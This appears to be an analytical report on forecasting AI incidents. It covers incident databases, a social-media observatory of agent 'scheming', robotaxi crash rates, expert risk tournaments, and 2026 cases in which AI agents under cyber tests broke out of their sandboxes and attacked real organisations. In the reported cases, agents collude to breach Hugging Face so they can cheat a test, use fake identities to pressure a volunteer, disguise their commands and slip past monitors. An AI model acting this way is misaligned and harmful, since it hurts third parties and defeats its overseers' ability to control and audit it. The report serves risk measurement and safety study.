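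To test the model, the team trained it on earlier years and compared its predictions for 2022 to 2024 with a simple baseline that extended the recent average. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when the count surged. The test is weak because all three years come from a single period of growth. A model that predicts growth will do well whenever growth continues, and the test could not show how it would perform if the count leveled off.

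Most of the forecast follows from the assumption that growth will continue. If the count kept rising by 55 percent a year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would be about nine times as high after five years, which is well inside the predicted range. The range may also be too narrow. In the data on self-driving cars and deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean, whereas a Poisson model assumes the two are equal. The hackathon team partly allowed for this by using the errors in their tests to adjust the range.

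The team states that it predicted recorded incidents, not harm. The difference is large because people have to record the incidents. Six to eleven times the 2025 count would be about 2,200 to 4,000 incidents a year, but the database added only 466 entries in the year to July 2026. The forecasters noted that one person had compiled half of the reports. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and more than 5,000 reports annotated by hand. Without more money or automation, the count could stall while harm kept rising. A new automated system could also double the count in a year when AI became safer.

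### The Loss of Control Observatory

News reports tend to omit the failures that matter most for forecasting loss of control over AI, since an AI agent that ignores an instruction rarely makes the news unless it does visible damage. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Loss of Control Observatory to look for such cases on social media. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the observatory's first five months, from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026.

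The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. Language models did most of the sorting.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap model removed the clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
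| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. But they also counted "scheming-related" behavior, which includes openly disobeying an instruction. A post scores 5 if it shows clear evidence and an ordinary mistake is the less likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor, or the source is somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5.

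Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice. In a less strategic case, an agent could not delete some files with one command, so it used another.

Two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts to check the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the chosen model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model's scoring is therefore about as reliable as a human's. It is harder to establish whether the posts are genuine, because people can fake screenshots or leave out the instruction that provoked the behavior.

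The most damaging incidents often showed the least clear evidence of scheming. One coding agent wiped an online course's servers and two and a half years of student work. Another deleted everything on a user's drive when asked to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that incompetence may explain these cases better than hidden goals do. For forecasting accidents, the agent's motive matters less than the fact that one mistaken command could do so much harm.

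The Observatory finds far more of these cases than the AIID. It counted 319 incidents between February 9 and March 12, 2026, while the AIID's batch for February to April contains seven workflow failures by agents and coding tools. The two use different thresholds, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it.

### Why 698 in 183,420 is not a failure rate

Dividing 698 incidents by 183,420 posts gives 0.4 percent. A search and a language model had already picked out those posts as possible complaints, and people who use an agent without trouble don't usually post a screenshot to say so. The 0.4 percent is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI conversations that go wrong.

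The figure also depends on how the researchers searched. Dividing the same 698 incidents by all 3.4 million collected posts gives 0.02 percent, about 18 times lower. Neither figure measures the true rate, because that requires knowing how many times an AI system could have misbehaved, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot determine.

The trend is more informative. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints is unlikely to explain the whole rise. However, people may have been using agents much more, since developers released several new models and tools for running agents during those months, including the popular OpenClaw.

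### Separating use, posting and misbehavior

The number of reported cases is the product of three things:

reported cases = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported

A 4.9-fold rise in reports could come from any combination of changes that multiply to 4.9. The figures for use and reporting in the examples below are invented.

| Growth in use | Growth in share reported | Change in failures per use |
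|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 times | Up 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 1.3 times | Up 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | Almost none |
| 5 times | 1.7 times | Down by about 40% |

The Observatory could therefore have seen the same rise whether agents had become more than twice as likely to misbehave or considerably less likely. Finding out which happened requires separate evidence on at least two of the three factors.

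Developers know how much people use their agents and could publish monthly totals. Researchers could estimate the share of failures that people report by asking a fixed group of users to log every failure and note which ones they posted. Researchers could also measure misbehavior directly by giving the same tasks to old and new models, although a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

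Epidemiologists also estimate unreported cases by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a search of X finds 300 incidents, a search of Reddit finds 200, and 20 appear in both. The X search found 20 of the 200 Reddit cases, or 10 percent, so the true total may be about 3,000. Dramatic cases are more likely to appear on both sites, which makes this estimate too low. Repeating the comparison every few months could still show whether the share of cases that people post is changing.

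Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for American chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They combined estimates of the number of users with OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occur and how often its models respond badly.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
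| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

The database count rose sixfold while the estimated failure rate fell by nearly half. Total harm still grew because use grew faster than the models improved. The estimates in the millions are very rough because the team applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. The bad-response rates come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so they are probably too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the team gave a 59 percent probability that use was rising while the failure rate fell, and a 10 percent probability that the failure rate was rising. They could not classify the rest.

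Surveys avoid some of these problems because the number of respondents is known. When Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed organizations, the share reporting AI incidents was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while the AIID's count rose by 55 percent. Among organizations with incidents, however, the share reporting three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent. Incidents may have become more frequent at organizations that already had them, though those organizations may also have been using more AI.

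### What compulsory reporting adds

A year without accident reports is evidence of safety if every company must report accidents and faces penalties for failing to, but if reporting is voluntary, accidents may have happened without being reported. California's rules for self-driving cars also require companies to report mileage, which makes it possible to calculate an accident rate.

The laws on general AI models do much less. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must report "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems to national authorities, and those involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover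 only a handful of developers and a few kinds of extreme event. A forecaster could learn from such reports that an extreme event had occurred, but could not calculate a rate without knowing how much the models had been used.

Companies have little reason to volunteer more. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to legal liability. To prevent a repeat, engineers need a frank internal account of what went wrong, but that account is also what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. McGregor therefore suggests that governments start with security incidents, which companies are already used to sharing. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

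The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models shows how much SB 53 leaves out. The AIID lists it as Incident 1604, an intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The same condition applies to theft of a model's weights (the numbers that define it). Other harm counts only if it results from one of the catastrophic risks defined in the statute.

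The remaining ground for a report is that a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The statute excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether a cybersecurity test counts as such a test, but breaking into another company's servers is not in itself deception of the developer. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the break-in anyway. A duty to report security incidents might have covered it if the law included attacks by AI systems as well as attacks on them.

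## Failures counted against a known amount of use

A list of incidents is far more useful when the total amount of use is also known. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Like the reports gathered from X, this list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the incidents came from.

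Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A forecaster can calculate a rate from these numbers, put a margin of error around it and compare it with the rate for another model. If the review had found no incidents, the forecaster could still have used the rule of three to estimate that the rate was probably below about 2 in 100,000 runs.

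### Robotaxis and human drivers

Self-driving taxis have one of the best records of failures counted against a known amount of use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
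|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Finding comparable figures for human drivers is the difficult part. Robotaxi companies must report any contact that allegedly caused damage, however slight. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of those Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Few people would call the police about a bump that small, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are. Waymo's main comparisons therefore cover only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

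The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, so it excludes freeways. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

The human injury rate includes an allowance for unreported crashes. The American road safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not suit every city. It makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those two comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

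Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi made two other cars collide without touching either, the crash would not count against Waymo, but police records would not count such a crash against a human driver either.

### What critics say of the comparison

Outsiders should check a company's study of its own product, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published such a check in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag gives the underlying rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate comes from 64 crashes through the end of 2024, so its 95 percent interval is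 about 1.0 to 1.6, which is too far below the human rate for chance alone to explain the gap.

The two studies agree much less about individual cities.

| City | Waymo's study, injury crashes | IIHS, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

Some disagreement is to be expected because the studies cover different periods and kinds of crash. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* attributes the Austin result partly to a small sample. For San Francisco, Streetsblog USA (2026) suspects that crashes are classified inconsistently as police-reportable.

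Waymo's own figures also show how much its comparison with human drivers depends on the benchmark. Its injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, but the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo compares best with human drivers in San Francisco mainly because the human rate there is so high.

Streetsblog USA also calls the human driver a "way too low" bar. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is still the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary trips. Someone deciding how safe a robotaxi ought to be might prefer to compare it with a sober, attentive driver, which would narrow the gap.

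Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The rates are therefore weak evidence about country roads or freeways. In August 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless tests on freeways in Dallas, and the 271 million miles are a poor basis for predicting the results of those tests.

### Why fatal crashes remain uncertain

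Over the distance Waymo drove, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. Because there were so few crashes, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent, but even an 85 percent reduction is large.

Deaths are rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so 271 million miles of average driving would lead to about three. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash over that distance, their true rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles by the rule of three, which is roughly the human average. Waymo would need more than 500 million miles without a death to show that its rate was at most half the human one.

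Cars that have far fewer serious crashes will probably cause fewer deaths, but the ratio of deaths to injuries among human drivers may not apply to them, because their mix of crashes is different. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The robotaxi was probably the car in front in most of those rear-end crashes, since IIHS found that Waymos hit other vehicles from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers do.

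Every car in the fleet also runs similar software. If a faulty update made hundreds of cars misread the same signal on the same morning, the result could be far worse than anything in the record so far. A faulty CrowdStrike update caused this kind of simultaneous failure in its customers' computers.

### The agent incidents of July and August 2026

Within three weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations. All the incidents happened during tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

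| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Runs | Tens of thousands | 141,006 reviewed | 122 |
| Runs with unauthorized action | About 700 joined the main attack | 6, later 7 | 10 |

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, mainly hoping to cheat on their test. They obtained limited private data.

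OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine the evidence over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is roughly 1 to 3 percent of the agents launched. But the agents recruited and encouraged one another, so a forecaster should not count this as 700 independent failures. The attack might not have happened if the first few agents had never made contact.

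The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had incorrectly told all three models that they had no internet access.

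AISI staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, places all three disclosures at Level 2 on a scale of loss of control that runs from 0 to 5. IST also found that in all three, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents live, and there was some route to the internet. A failure rate from these tests applies only where all three conditions hold, so a forecaster needs to know how often they occur together.

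### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's July figures give a rate of about 4 unauthorized intrusions per 100,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 1.6 to 9.3.

The six runs were probably not independent. Four of them used the same model on the same exercise and attacked the same company, so those four probably failed for the same reason. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives a rate of about 2 per 100,000, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2. The upper limit is 14 times the lower one, compared with six times when counting runs.

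Both the numerator and the denominator later changed. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, from a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. The model had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried to stop seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an unrelated third party's system.

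Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further cases of similar severity. Dividing the seven runs by 481 million gives about 1.5 per 100 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, even though the models had done almost exactly the same things. Someone could therefore choose a denominator to reassure or alarm the public.

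### Which runs belong in the denominator

The smaller denominator would be the better one. A model cannot attack a real company during a test that has no route to the internet, so including such tests is like including parked cars in a crash rate. The July rate combines two separate things:

intrusions per run = share of runs with internet access open × intrusions per run with access open

The first factor depends on how carefully people set up the tests, and the second on how the model behaves. Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but its July disclosure does not include the number of runs in which access was actually open.

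| If access was open in | Chance of an intrusion in such a run |
|---|---|
| All 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| 10,000 runs | 0.06% |
| 1,000 runs | 0.6% |
| 100 runs | 6% |

AISI's test provides the missing kind of denominator, a count of runs in which internet access was open. Agents acted outside the scope of the test in 10 of the 122 runs (8 percent), a rate about 1,900 times Anthropic's July figure.

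| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

For Mythos 5, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate is about 10 to 36 percent if the runs were independent. It should be wider, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence. Even if they misbehaved in about 7 percent of such runs, they would still have a 1 in 20 chance of completing their combined 44 runs without a failure.

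Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems, whereas AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts. Mistakes in some of AISI's instructions made the exercise wrongly appear unsolvable to agents unless they went outside that scope, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is under other conditions.

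Impossible tasks seem to matter almost as much as open internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A company whose agents mostly do feasible work should expect a much lower rate than these tests produced.

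A run may not be the right unit either. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI reports that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that works for 20 hours has many more opportunities to go wrong than one that finishes in five minutes. Insurers count a taxi's miles instead of its trips for the same reason, and hours of work might be the closest equivalent for agents.

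### Failures that nobody noticed

The count of failures may be too low. Before publishing its July disclosure, Anthropic reached two of the three organizations it covered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company did not discover the January incident until August, despite a very large search.

Anthropic had 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read, so it used software to select 9.2 million and had Claude review those. This is a sensible way to search, but a model can make the same mistake as the model it is checking. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the old incidents, the monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the victims as simulated.

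Agents may also interfere with the record, a problem that the count of car crashes doesn't have. METR found that in about 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts it examined, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### From one version to the next

Even a reliable failure rate for one model might not apply to the next. In one test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 tried to get out of a sandbox, or isolated test environment, in 59 percent of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 tried in none. A forecast for Mythos 5.1 based on the older model's rate would have been far too high.

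After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built simulations of them and ran eight of its models through each. One simulation recreated a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another produced the figures above. It gave models ordinary technical work that they could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
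|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, the first four models average 27 percent, so using them as the reference class for Mythos 5 would have predicted a third of its actual rate. The rate more than doubles or falls by more than half in three of the seven steps from one model to the next down the column. Chance explains little of this, since 150 runs give an interval of only about 75 to 88 percent for Mythos 5.

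The models also rank differently in the two columns. Sonnet 4.6 scores worst on the sandbox test but better than Mythos 5.1 on the hacking exercise. A model's record on one kind of misbehavior therefore doesn't reliably predict its record on another, even a closely related one.

Earlier models still show how widely rates vary. If the next model is like another random draw from the same group, its rate is equally likely to fall in any of the nine positions among the eight existing ones. It has a 1 in 9 chance of being the highest so far, a 1 in 9 chance of being the lowest, and a 7 in 9 chance of falling in between, which on the hacking exercise means between 12 and 82 percent. That range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast.

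Developers are trying to reduce the rate, so the next model is not really a random draw. Anthropic thinks models had learned to exploit flaws in their training exercises, which is called *reward hacking*, and that removing the flawed exercises helped. A simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack supports this. None of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38 percent of runs. Two models that share a name can therefore belong in different reference classes if their training differed.

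Failure rates can also rise. According to IST, earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle as the ones that escaped in July, and had given up. A forecaster who counted those earlier attempts would have found no escapes, and that record would have been a poor guide to the July models. OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the escape, so the rate was already changing before there was a finished model to test.

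Test environments also change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes measures the company took after the incidents, including closer monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testing partners. If these measures work, future tests will have fewer open routes to the internet, and the July rate will overstate the risk even for models that behave no better than before.

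Earlier models are thus a fair reference class for setting a wide starting range, but a poor one for estimating a single figure. The range should narrow only when the new model has its own record on tasks like those it will do.

### Tests that models may recognize as tests

Most of these rates come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. The usual worry is that it will behave better. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, warned that this might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed.

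The summer's incidents suggest that tests can also overstate how often models would cause serious harm in real use. In every run of the simulated hacking exercise with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of those runs. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The models were right that they were in a simulation, and they might have held back if the victims had been real.

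That is less reassuring because Mythos 5 also concluded that the real internet was not real. Anthropic found that the model read the evidence selectively and kept attacking even when researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that it was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A belief that nothing is real can therefore inflate the failure rate in a test and also cause a failure outside one.

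Small changes to a model's input can greatly change its behavior. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with different information inserted and measured how often the model went on to access or attack the real company's system.

| Information added | Model continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

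The model was already treating the company as real, so more evidence that it was real changed little. Its behavior depended on whether it interpreted the action as permitted. A failure rate from a test with vague instructions may therefore be almost no help in predicting failures in a workplace that gives clear instructions, even for the same model and task.

Anthropic gives two more reasons not to apply its test rates to ordinary use. The software that ran its simulations was meant to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often customers give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits. Tests can also miss a problem entirely, as Anthropic's checks before release did. They did not reveal that misbehavior this severe was possible, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

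Anthropic thinks such incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Customers rarely ask for a cyberattack, and released models have safety filters that were off in these tests. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three July incidents. But ordinary use involves far more runs than any test. To take invented numbers, if the rate in ordinary use were 10,000 times lower than Anthropic's July figure and customers started a billion agent runs a month, there would be about four intrusions a month. Developers could replace these guesses by searching a random sample of ordinary runs and publishing the number searched and the failures found.

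## Expert forecasts and step-by-step risk models

Forecasts of AI catastrophe or extinction rest largely on judgment because there are no past cases to count. Forecasters can ask people for the probability of the whole event, or split the event into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Splitting lets them use past cases for the steps that have a record, but they must also work out how the steps affect one another.

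### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of the whole event is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and *superforecasters*, who had been unusually good at predicting events up to about two years ahead. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them.

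Nobody can yet score a forecast for the year 2100, so the organizers offered bonuses for writing explanations that persuaded others and for predicting what other participants would say, both of which they could measure sooner.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

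In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, a far higher threshold than the 50 deaths used elsewhere in this report.

The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement attributed the disagreement over AI mostly to whether people took the inside or the outside view, rather than to how soon they expected powerful AI. The outside view favors a low figure because no technology has caused human extinction. But superforecasters earned their reputations largely on questions about politics and world events, which have much clearer reference classes than AI does.

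The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from people's general outlook rather than from what they knew about AI.

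The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than who answers it. When the organizers asked members of the public about extinction using odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees thought wording would affect tournament participants less, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters.

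Few participants changed their minds. Some later blamed the slow written discussions, and one suspected that team loyalty had made people stubborn. The institute has since tried a more structured debate between worried and skeptical forecasters.

### How the forecasts have done so far

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more.

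| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

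The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four largely reflect AI improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were nearly identical in accuracy. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million metric tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules which assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

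The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts, so it could not use short-term accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whether 0.38 or 3 percent is closer to the truth. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which is a reason to consult many people but not to prefer one group.

More questions resolve in 2030, but the ones about disasters may reveal little. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters gave a 0.01 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by then. If none happens, that will hardly help us choose between their forecast and one 100 times higher, because the outcome was 99.99 percent likely under the first and 99 percent likely under the second.

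### Splitting an attack into steps

Forecasters can make a question easier by splitting it into parts that resemble things that have already happened. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for attacks that people carry out with AI's help:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

This is the average of the compound Poisson model, with unsuccessful attempts included. Each factor can have its own reference class. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, police records might help estimate the number of attempts, and insurance claims might help estimate the cost. The probability of success can be split further, since an attacker has to complete several steps.

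Here is an example with invented numbers. Criminals make 100 attempts a year to shut down factories, and each success costs $10 million. An attack has four steps, and half of attackers can complete any given step. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, and the expected harm is $62.5 million a year.

But suppose half the attackers are skilled and complete each step 90 percent of the time, while the rest do so 10 percent of the time. The average across all attackers is still 50 percent for each step, but most of the unskilled attackers fail at the first step, so those who reach the second are mostly skilled.

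| Step | Success rate if steps are independent | Success rate among attackers who get that far |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 50% | 50% |
| Take over more computers | 50% | 82% |
| Avoid detection | 50% | 89% |
| Stop production | 50% | 90% |
| **Whole attack** | **6%** | **33%** |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$62.5 million** | **$328 million** |

Assuming independence makes the expected harm about five times too low, even though every average is correct. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one applies to the attackers who have completed all the earlier steps.

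Capable AI could have the same effect as skill. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so an attacker with such a model would do better at several steps. Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high, for example when breaking into the network sets off an alarm that makes the later steps harder.

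### Cyberattacks have a record to start from

The nonprofit SaferAI has done some of the most detailed work of this kind. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the risk without AI, using historical frequencies and case studies, and then ask experts how AI changes each part. To check whether their reviewers were paying attention, they secretly altered 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers would notice large errors, but only one expert was tested.

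*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The researchers link the estimates to AI models' scores on hacking tests. For example, they might ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to break into a company's network using a model that can solve a particular test problem and all easier ones. As models improve, forecasters can look up the estimate for the new score without consulting the experts again.

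Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions about ransomware attacks on small companies. They agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and their estimates of these quantities diverged further as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Even a structured panel therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many people would attack and how much harm they would do.

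Only 9 of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part, and each had to make about 50 estimates for this one kind of attack. For the other eight kinds, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts. On the ransomware questions, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The increase in total risk implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase implied by the model's.

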